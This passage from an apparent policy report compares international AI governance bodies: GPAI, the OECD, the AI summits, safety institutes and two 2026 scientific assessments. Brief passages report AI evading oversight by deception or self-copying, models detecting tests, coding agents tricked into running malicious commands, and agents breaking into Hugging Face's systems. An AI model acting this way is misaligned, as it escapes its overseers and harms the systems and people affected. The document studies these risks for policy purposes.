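GPAI grew out of a French and Canadian plan for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Under a draft *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, participants were to promote democratic institutions, press freedom and the free market. The project changed its name and started work in June 2020. Its founders were the EU and 14 countries, including India, Mexico and Singapore.

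The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat, but GPAI was a separate body. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) required its publications to state that they did not represent the OECD's views. GPAI concentrated on applied projects and left high-level norms to others. A two-thirds majority could overrule a member's objection to a decision.

Under this arrangement, GPAI lacked a suitable structure, a stable budget and a clear mission, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024). The hosting agreement between Canada, France and the OECD was due to end in December 2023, and members failed to agree on a new one. They extended it by six months while a working group looked for a solution. The group proposed either a secretariat outside the OECD or a joint partnership with it. Members chose the partnership and announced it in New Delhi in July 2024.

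A concept note by GPAI (2024) sets out the new rules. A Plenary of all members meets at least twice a year and approves reports, the work programme and new members. A smaller Steering Group prepares the Plenary's decisions, and ministers meet as the GPAI Council, normally once a year. Business, trade unions and civil society can speak in these bodies but do not take part in decisions. Other intergovernmental organisations, such as UNESCO, can be observers.

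The merger widened GPAI but gave every member a veto, including over who may join, because all decisions now require consensus. It also cut the annual fee from €54,000 to €20,000 for countries that do not already pay into the OECD's core budget.

GPAI's current members are the 38 OECD countries and the EU, plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. China is not a member. A country that wants to join must meet three conditions, which OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists:

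- It adheres to the OECD AI Principles.
- It has shown that it actively promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights".
- It can nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute.

The admission of Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, suggests that members have some freedom in how they apply the human-rights condition. GPAI now differs somewhat from the club of democracies that the French and Canadian draft described.

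GPAI members take part "on an equal footing", whether or not they belong to the OECD. This is largely true within GPAI, but its budget is part of the OECD's overall budget, which only OECD members vote on. India, which is not an OECD member, can help decide what GPAI studies but has no vote on the AI Principles that GPAI exists to promote.

The consensus rule also means that GPAI cannot agree on anything that the United States, still a member, opposes. When GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, the two co-chairs, Singapore and South Korea, issued a summary, whereas both ministerial meetings in 2024 had produced declarations. The summary (GPAI, 2026) does not explain the change, so it is not evidence of a dispute. According to the summary, ministers supported more data on computing power and investment, further work on AI agents, and a policy toolkit for economies worldwide,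 which GPAI would develop with countries and organisations outside its membership.

### What companies report under the Hiroshima code

The OECD also works for the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. In 2024 it asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies apply the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that year and launched it in February 2025.

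The questions follow the code's 11 actions. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that companies describe, among other things, how they assess and manage risks, report incidents and share information. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

The first 19 organisations' reports came out in April 2025, and by the end of that year there were 25 reports from nine countries. (The OECD's submission to the Global Dialogue gives 25 reports by nine organisations, apparently a mistake.) The OECD told the Dialogue that the exercise had helped companies coordinate their own teams and compare themselves with international standards, though the evidence for this comes from the participants themselves.

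In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version. It has separate questions for organisations that develop AI models, build applications or only use AI, and it covers AI agents. More than 50 organisations promised to report under it, according to the OECD (2026). By late November, fewer than half of them had a new report on the OECD's public list. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those without one, although Amazon had reported in 2025.

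The list then held 60 reports, 35 of them from October and November 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, 16 of which had reported in both years. The organisations included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. Ten of the new reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had no reports on the list the year before. Meta was not named on the list, and no report came from China.

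Wider participation is little evidence that the leading developers follow the code. Reporting is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for not reporting. The OECD does not check the reports before it publishes them, and it warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. Readers can use the reports to compare what companies say about themselves, and journalists or regulators can hold a company to its published answers, but the reports alone don't show whether those answers are true.

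### What the links with the UN have produced

The OECD has had observer status in the General Assembly since 1998, so it can attend the Global Dialogue as an intergovernmental organisation. Its links with the UN on AI include a joint announcement and the use of OECD data in UN reports.

The announcement of 22 September 2024 was the most ambitious of them. In it, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, and the OECD's deputy head, Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, promised "enhanced collaboration" focused on regular assessments of AI's risks and opportunities (UN, 2024). The OECD said in *More partnerships, more insights, better tools* (2024) that it would give more details in early 2025.

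No joint assessment appears to have followed by late 2026, and the OECD's list of its contributions to UN work on AI includes none. One likely reason is that governments gave much the same job to the UN Panel, which they agreed to create in the Global Digital Compact on the day of the announcement. The OECD has its own expert assessments, so the two organisations now assess AI separately.

The OECD and the UN have an older link through GlobalPolicy.AI, a website they launched in 2021 with UNESCO, the World Bank, the Council of Europe and three other organisations. It was meant to give policymakers a single place to find all eight organisations' work on AI. The partners also hoped it would strengthen their cooperation and later bring in others, according to the OECD's *GlobalPolicy.AI unites the work of eight international organisations on artificial intelligence*. There is little sign that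 it has led to joint policy work. When the UN asked in 2026 which existing initiatives the Global Dialogue should build on, the OECD named GPAI and the Hiroshima reporting framework but not GlobalPolicy.AI.

The OECD also contributes to UN meetings and consultations. In March 2024 it commented on the interim report of the UN's advisory body on AI. At the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting open to governments, companies and civil society, the OECD held a session on putting its AI Principles into practice. Speakers from Costa Rica, India and Niger took part, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI* (2025). These exchanges have not produced a shared programme of work.

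The UN Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 cited several OECD resources, according to the OECD. Of the links between the two organizations, this one has had the clearest result, and it needed no agreement. The resources included the OECD's AI policy observatory, which has a database of more than 2,200 policy initiatives that governments have checked, and a monitor that uses AI language models to collect news reports of AI incidents. The monitor can only find incidents that journalists have reported, so it probably misses many in countries where the press rarely covers AI. Even so, few other sources allow this kind of comparison across countries, and the UN Panel would have had to spend time and money to build its own.

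There is some evidence that the OECD's and the UN's work on AI fits together. Turobov, Coyle and Harding, in *Moving beyond competition*, examined 714 policy documents from the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization and NATO, dated from 2016 to March 2024. They found that the four organisations' approaches to AI complemented each other without formal coordination. But they studied only what the organisations wrote, using ChatGPT to help sort the themes, and 363 of the documents came from the OECD while only 63 came from the UN. Organisations can also duplicate each other's work even when their documents are compatible. The documents predate the UN Panel, the Global Dialogue and WAICO.

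### Whether a group of mostly rich states can set standards for everyone

The main objection to a larger role for the OECD is that it would leave many countries out of the decisions. *Governing AI for Humanity*, by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, says in its principles that AI governance should be universal and rest on the UN Charter and international law. By that standard, a text adopted by a few dozen mostly rich countries is a poor basis for global rules, however good its content, because other countries would join a discussion whose terms were already set. The NYU Center on International Cooperation likewise argues that the UN must lead.

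The OECD replies that access to a meeting is not enough. It told the Global Dialogue that "inclusion is helpful, but meaningful participation should be the end goal", and that countries need knowledge and capacity before they can participate meaningfully. It offers its definitions, data and policy advice to help them do so. It also points to GPAI's members on six continents and says that it works with more than 100 countries.

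The newest example is the AI Policy Toolkit, an online guide for governments that the OECD launched in June 2026. Governments can use it to see how far their policies match the OECD AI Principles and what to work on next. The OECD designed it through workshops with participants from Africa, Asia, Europe, and Latin America and the Caribbean. However, Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* lists only OECD members among the contributing countries: Costa Rica, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

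This reply is most convincing about usefulness. A government with a small staff and no AI law can save months of drafting by using a tested definition from the OECD, without joining anything. The OECD is also right that attending a UN meeting does not by itself give a country influence.

The reply is weaker on who decides. In its submission, the OECD says the Dialogue is valuable partly for "enhancing the reach of existing frameworks", which would bring more countries to existing standards without giving them a way to change them. GPAI only partly solves this, because applicants must first accept the Principles and have AI experts to nominate, which is hardest for the countries with the least capacity. Senegal is GPAI's only African member, and no African country has a vote in the OECD Council.

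## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

A government needs only an invitation from the host to join an AI summit, whereas GPAI has entry conditions. Between November 2023 and February 2026, the number of countries endorsing a summit declaration rose from 28 to 87, and the declarations' main subject changed from catastrophic risks to access and economic development.

### How the series works without an organisation

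Each host runs its own summit. Switzerland, which will host the next summit in 2027, expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs. It will accept sponsors but promises their money will not influence the agenda or the political results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

Governments volunteer to host, and the current host helps the next one prepare. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), Swiss minister Albert Rösti expressed interest in hosting at the Paris summit in 2025. Switzerland then worked closely with India on its plans and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit. President Guy Parmelin announced there in February 2026 that Switzerland would host in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, as Swissinfo (2026) reported.

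Officials negotiate the declaration before the summit, so leaders mostly decide there whether their country will endorse a finished text. All EU member states had voted to endorse the Paris text by the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The New Delhi draft sent to EU delegations left the number of participating countries blank (Council of the EU).

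Companies make voluntary pledges alongside the governments' declaration, and nobody is responsible for following up on either. At Bletchley Park, for example, some participants suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, and that governments should test models during training. Participants agreed to return to these ideas in South Korea and France, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The Seoul texts covered the related questions of outside testing and when a risk becomes severe, but none of this was in the New Delhi declaration. A permanent secretariat could have put it back on the agenda.

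| Summit | Theme | Governments behind the main text | Notable refusals or absences | China's part | Most durable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of the most advanced AI | 28 countries and the EU | None among the leading AI powers | Endorsed | International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU | China | Attended but did not sign | Network of AI safety institutes |
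| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | More than 50 countries and the EU | United States, United Kingdom | Endorsed | Coalition on AI and the environment |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI and its use for development | 87 countries and the EU | None among the leading AI powers | Endorsed | Too early to tell |

### Severe risks at Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government called the first summit, a small meeting of about 150 people, to discuss "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Governments recognised in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States and China endorsed this wording, and New Zealand added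 its name almost a year later.

Development was already part of the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments welcomed policies to help poorer countries build AI capacity. But the summit's practical results all concerned safety. Several countries commissioned the International AI Safety Report and agreed with leading developers that governments should test new models before release. Britain also announced the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

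Britain and South Korea co-chaired the second summit six months later and gave innovation and inclusivity the same priority as safety. The summit produced two government texts. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the first, which the UK government published as *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They said they aimed to engage with the UN, the OECD, GPAI and others, but did not set out how.

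The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a second text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024), which was more specific about danger than the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers described AI that could help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and AI that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which such risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit, but that summit produced no common government thresholds.

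China signed neither text, although Chinese officials, researchers and companies took part in the discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The document does not explain why China did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, were also missing from the list of signatories.

### Access and adoption at Paris and New Delhi

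France replaced "safety" in the summit's name with "action" and invited a wider range of participants, who came from more than 100 countries. The summit's statement opens with their wish to "advance the public interest and to bridge digital divides", in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

China and India signed the Paris summit's statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, according to Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Britain found the text too vague about global governance and too weak on national security, while the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his Paris speech against excessive regulation and too much focus on safety.

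At the Paris summit, France, the UN Environment Programme and the ITU set up a coalition to reduce AI's environmental impact, which linked the summits directly to the UN. It began with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Those figures are evidence of interest, but they don't measure whether the members have since used less energy.

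The New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. It also won the widest support. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, as endorsers. The countries include the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia, and number more than twice WAICO's founding members. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) instead counts 88 countries and organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91, perhaps because some governments signed late.

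The declaration won wide agreement because it commits governments to little. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. In most sections governments only "take note of" or "recognize" a project, such as a charter on wider access to AI resources, a collection of AI uses that other countries could copy, or a network of scientific institutions. Because the text gives no international body authority over American companies, the United States could endorse it in the same week that Kratsios rejected global governance of AI.

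The summits' focus moved away from risk between the first and last declarations. At Bletchley Park, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The word "risk" appears more than a dozen times in the Bletchley Declaration, while the New Delhi text does not contain "risk", "safety" or "harm".

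### What became of the Seoul company commitments

On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government. Others had joined by February 2025, when the government updated the list in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

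Each company promised to publish a safety policy before the Paris summit. The policy had to set out how the company would assess its models, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model came close to that level. If a company could not keep the risks below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy" the model. This is the strongest promise anyone has made at an AI summit, but each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it.

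Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies with these elements in 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models. By March 2025, 12 companies had published a policy, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon but no Chinese developer. Most of the largest Western signatories therefore met the deadline set by the commitments, while the Chinese signatories missed it.

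Companies can also rewrite their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax some safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. Such a change makes the promise to hold back a dangerous model less reliable, though it does not clearly break the Seoul commitments, which left the details to each company.

Lawmakers have since made part of the pledge compulsory. A California law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine a company that ignores its framework, which no summit host could do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a similar requirement for companies that sign it.

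### The network of AI safety institutes

The Seoul summit's other lasting result was cooperation between government bodies that test AI. By May 2024 the United States, Japan and Singapore had followed Britain in setting up AI safety institutes, according to the UK government. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to connect such bodies.

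The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed the leaders' statement in Seoul, while Germany and Italy had signed it but were not separate founding members.

In their first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta. Later exercises covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and models' behaviour in different languages. The exercise on agents covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The institutes ran these tests mainly to make their methods comparable, because small differences in how two teams run a test can change the result. The network does not approve models for release.

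In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States had renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. All three new names dropped the word "safety", which also fell out of favor in the summit declarations. The network continued its technical work, however, and is one of the few arrangements from the early summits in which the second Trump administration still participates.

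China was not among the network's founders and had not joined by the time the network changed its name. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as their country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association could work with the network on behalf of Chinese researchers, but the network's joint tests began without China, which is home to most of the strongest openly available models.

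### Whether wider attendance was worth the change

Critics say the summits gave up the task Britain created them for. Down To Earth reported that the Paris summit had "sidelined" discussion of AI risks, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. The series had been unusual in bringing heads of government and the leading developers together to discuss severe risks, which neither the Global Dialogue nor the OECD does.

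Supporters of the change answer that a few governments cannot legitimately decide what the world should worry about. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, and many have more immediate concerns, such as a lack of computing power or training for officials. Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and 12 are on the New Delhi list. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* also expresses hope that the next summit can move beyond "polarised debates about doom or blind acceleration" to the practical uses of AI.

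The summits' wider attendance is a gain, but it has mattered less since July 2026, when nearly twice as many countries attended the Global Dialogue in Geneva as endorsed the New Delhi text. Governments now have a more inclusive place to discuss development, but no comparable meeting of leaders on severe risks.

Governments also probably did not need to drop references to severe risks to attract more countries, since Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria all accepted the Bletchley wording. Changes in the hosts' priorities and in American policy after January 2025 probably explain more of the shift, though the public record does not show who removed what from the drafts.

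Still, the critics may overrate what the early summits achieved. Governments missed their own target for risk thresholds even when safety was the main topic. The expert report and the institutes have continued with little help from the later declarations. The greater loss is political, because leaders no longer have a regular occasion to tell each other what they would do about a dangerous model.

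### Geneva in 2027

The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the title "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss government's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Safety is therefore back in the official programme, although Switzerland has not said whether this will include the severe risks that ministers discussed in Seoul.

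Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is leading the preparations. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society will be able to contribute before the summit through a series of events called "Road to Geneva". An earlier consultation on the summit's aims drew 55 submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. India remains involved, and in October 2026 Parmelin called it a key partner for the summit, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026).

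Switzerland has cited Geneva's international institutions as a reason to hold the summit there. Rösti announced the dates at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 and said Switzerland wanted to connect norm-setting more closely with science and practical uses of AI, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also wanted developing countries to take part fully.

It is less clear how formal the link with the UN will be. The ITU's AI for Good summit is due to open on the same day at the same exhibition centre, and *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, a calendar entry from the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, says the two will run side by side. Switzerland helped to convene AI for Good in 2026, according to UNITAC's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*. The Indian news agency ANI reported in *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026)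 that the ITU and other UN partners would co-host the Geneva summit. But the Swiss government's announcements of August 2026 do not mention a co-host and leave the preparations to Swiss federal departments.

Sharing a venue would make it easier for ministers from poorer countries to attend both events on one trip, but it would not give the ITU a say in the summit's declaration. The Global Dialogue will meet in New York seven weeks earlier. The Swiss hosts could take up any common understandings that governments reach there, but the August announcements contain no plan to do so.

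## Who assesses the science for governments

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley Park, and the UN Panel released its first report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, so governments may reasonably ask why they need both reports. The OECD publishes separate studies, which both teams have used.

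### How the UN chose its Panel

The UN held an open call for applications to its Scientific Panel on AI. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Secretary-General Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. He announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The General Assembly then appointed all 40, over American objections, for a three-year term that began on 12 February.

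The UN General Assembly's resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and it bars UN staff from serving. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, so the 40 members come from 37 countries. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one, so the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

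An American diplomat complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The open call for candidates partly addresses this complaint, but Guterres made the final selection, and governments voted on his list without a choice between rival candidates.

Candidates for the Panel must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Published disclosures would make the allegation easier to judge, although such ties would not prove that anyone had altered a finding.

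### Who can change the UN Panel's text

The Panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It must present one report a year at the Global Dialogue and can publish shorter briefs at any time. Its reports are meant to be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies.

Governments do not approve the text, unlike at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, where member governments go through the summary of each major report line by line. When Bengio presented the AI report, he said that people who had seen the "political wrangling" over that summary had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart, according to a United Nations transcript of the briefing.

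A journalist at the same briefing doubted that this would work, because climate scientists had spent decades describing a problem without getting governments to solve it. Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue exists to discuss policy, and that scientists can still argue for policies elsewhere.

Government approval is slow and can weaken a text, but it makes the findings harder for governments to disown. The UN Panel gave up that advantage for speed and independence. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need science that takes account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. In his view, institutions that fail to balance the two lose their authority.

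Governments still have some influence. The General Assembly can question the co-chairs up to twice a year, and it did so on 19 June 2026, 12 days before the report came out. It may also decide the future of the Panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact.

The Panel's funding is another possible source of pressure. Its donors are three rich countries, Germany, Japan and Spain, and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The Panel is meant to serve 193 countries, and its secretariat writes that it could not have done its work without these donors. The UN supplies the secretariat, and UN agencies lent staff to take notes. The people who helped with drafting answered to the Panel on substance.

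The preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026, four months after the Panel's first meeting. Members met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. Ressa said they had written the text in about a month and a half.

The report shows signs of haste. Its executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the economics chapter gives roughly 60%, for the United States only, and compares 2018 with 1940. The Panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to its press release (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

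Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on". The report itself claims only a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Readers can therefore take its main findings as widely shared among the 40 members, but some members may not accept a particular sentence.

### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

The Safety Report has no founding resolution and no membership rules. Britain's AI Security Institute runs its secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists no donors, so it is unclear how the two institutions share the cost.

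More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, but a much smaller team wrote it. The work has three stages:

1. A team of more than 30 people, led by Bengio, writes the drafts, and outside specialists comment on early versions.
2. A full draft goes to an Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.
3. The writers consider the comments and decide which to accept.

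Governments take part in the second stage. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members give technical feedback but have no veto. The United States did not nominate anyone, although many of the writers work at American universities and research groups.

The industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies know their own systems better than any outsider and can correct mistakes, but they also have an interest in how the report describes the risks. The main protection against bias in their comments is the writers' right to reject them.

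Bengio and his colleagues published the International AI Safety Report (2026) on 3 February, in time for the New Delhi summit later that month. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Like the UN Panel, they make no specific policy recommendations.

They cover only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, and concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable of these systems. The 2025 edition was broader and also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

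### What the OECD's experts contribute

The OECD's member governments decide what its staff and experts work on and fund most of that work through the organisation's budget. Members nominate the experts for GPAI's studies. The OECD has no standing scientific panel like the UN's and does not combine its findings into one yearly report.

GPAI decides by consensus, so a single government can delay a report. This gives governments more formal control over GPAI's reports than over the UN Panel's report or the Safety Report.

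The OECD's studies have nevertheless become useful sources for both. Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress than today. Governments can use them to test their plans against several possible futures, since nobody can say which is right.

The UN Panel draws on the OECD's work on competition and disinformation. It cites an OECD paper for the finding that single companies hold 80% or more of the market at some steps in the supply of advanced AI. It also uses an OECD study of 23 countries, which found that few had national strategies against disinformation.

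### What the two 2026 reports found

| Question | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are capabilities growing? | Quickly but unevenly; progress could slow, continue or accelerate by 2030 | Quickly, with no slowdown and possibly an acceleration |
| Are safeguards adequate? | They are improving but have significant limitations | They are falling behind, and reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems are lacking |
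| How concentrated is computing power? | No separate chapter or section | Very; the United States and China have about 90% of the power in the largest known clusters |

#### The pace of capabilities

The reports agree on the direction of progress and differ partly because of their dates. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from tasks of less than ten minutes a year earlier.

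The UN Panel had data up to May 2026. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very difficult questions, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The Panel also reproduced a chart of the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. That length had been doubling every 6.6 months, and every 4.6 months since October 2024.

Bengio and colleagues pay more attention to the possibility that progress will stall, for example because of shortages of data or energy. The UN Panel mentions the same shortages but puts more emphasis on acceleration. At the launch, Bengio said there was no evidence for some researchers' belief that AI had reached a plateau. Leading models have since far exceeded the figures in both reports.

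Both reports call the difficulty this creates for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may choose measures that do not work, but if they wait for firm evidence, it may come too late. The UN Panel took the term from the Safety Report, which it cites at least seven times.

#### Safeguards

Both groups found that AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less reliable. Both also found that most safety measures are voluntary and that developers control much of the information about their own systems. The UN Panel writes that assurance of safety largely depends on "developer goodwill", again drawing on the Safety Report.

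According to the Safety Report, attackers find it harder than before to make a model produce harmful answers, although rewording a request or splitting it into small steps can still work. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy but conclude that several layers of protection are more robust than one.

The UN Panel is more pessimistic, warning that the gap between capabilities and the management of risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It had newer evidence on cybersecurity, including tests of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Panel also reports that attackers could trick widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

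The clearest difference concerns loss of control. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". The UN Panel's first thematic brief, published in September, was on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. Researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: an unintended goal, the capability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. Bengio said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

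The two statements conflict less than they appear to. The Safety Report uses "loss of control" for AI that operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The UN Panel's definition is wider and covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI's agents could meet the Panel's definition without meeting the Safety Report's. The brief also does not predict a severe loss of control.

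Even so, the September evidence is more worrying than anything available for the Safety Report in February. A minister who read only that report would have an outdated picture, which is a good argument for publishing short briefs between annual reports.

#### Computing power

The reports differ most on the concentration of AI, which the UN Panel treats as one of its main findings. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models that year.

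The Panel says that countries relying on foreign models and data centres may gain access to AI while losing practical control over it, and that a supplier could pressure them by withdrawing computing power. The Panel suggests that several countries may need to pool money, data and energy to develop advanced AI.

The Safety Report treats computing power mainly as something that makes AI systems more capable. Bengio and colleagues note that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adoption is probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword that the report reviews the concentration of power, but the report's chapter on risks to society has only two sections, one on jobs and one on human autonomy.

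A government without its own AI industry will therefore find the UN report more useful on dependence. The report gives much less help to an official deciding what tests or safeguards to require from a developer.

### What each report leaves out

The UN Panel covers far more subjects in a much shorter text, with 46 pages before the references. It reviews the benefits of AI in medicine, schools and farming alongside the harms, and has sections on children's rights, elections and the environment.

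This breadth allows an assessment to cover problems such as mistranslation. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Such errors can kill, and a report on the most advanced risks could easily miss them.

The Safety Report has about 150 pages before its glossary and covers fewer subjects in more depth. It has full sections on biological and chemical risks, technical safeguards, and models that anyone can download. It reports that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help beginners make weapons.

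The UN Panel lists the malicious use of biology and chemistry among the areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It must also leave out the military aspects of that subject, and autonomous weapons.

Neither team is supposed to recommend policies, but the UN Panel comes close. It describes moving from moderating content to regulating the design of systems as the "most urgent governance shift required". This is a judgement about policy, even if the Panel has evidence for it.

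The Panel calls the AI summits, the OECD's partnership with GPAI, China's annual World AI Conference and several other forums "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. The UN's membership is a real argument for such a platform, but the Panel is itself a UN body.

### The part of Chinese experts

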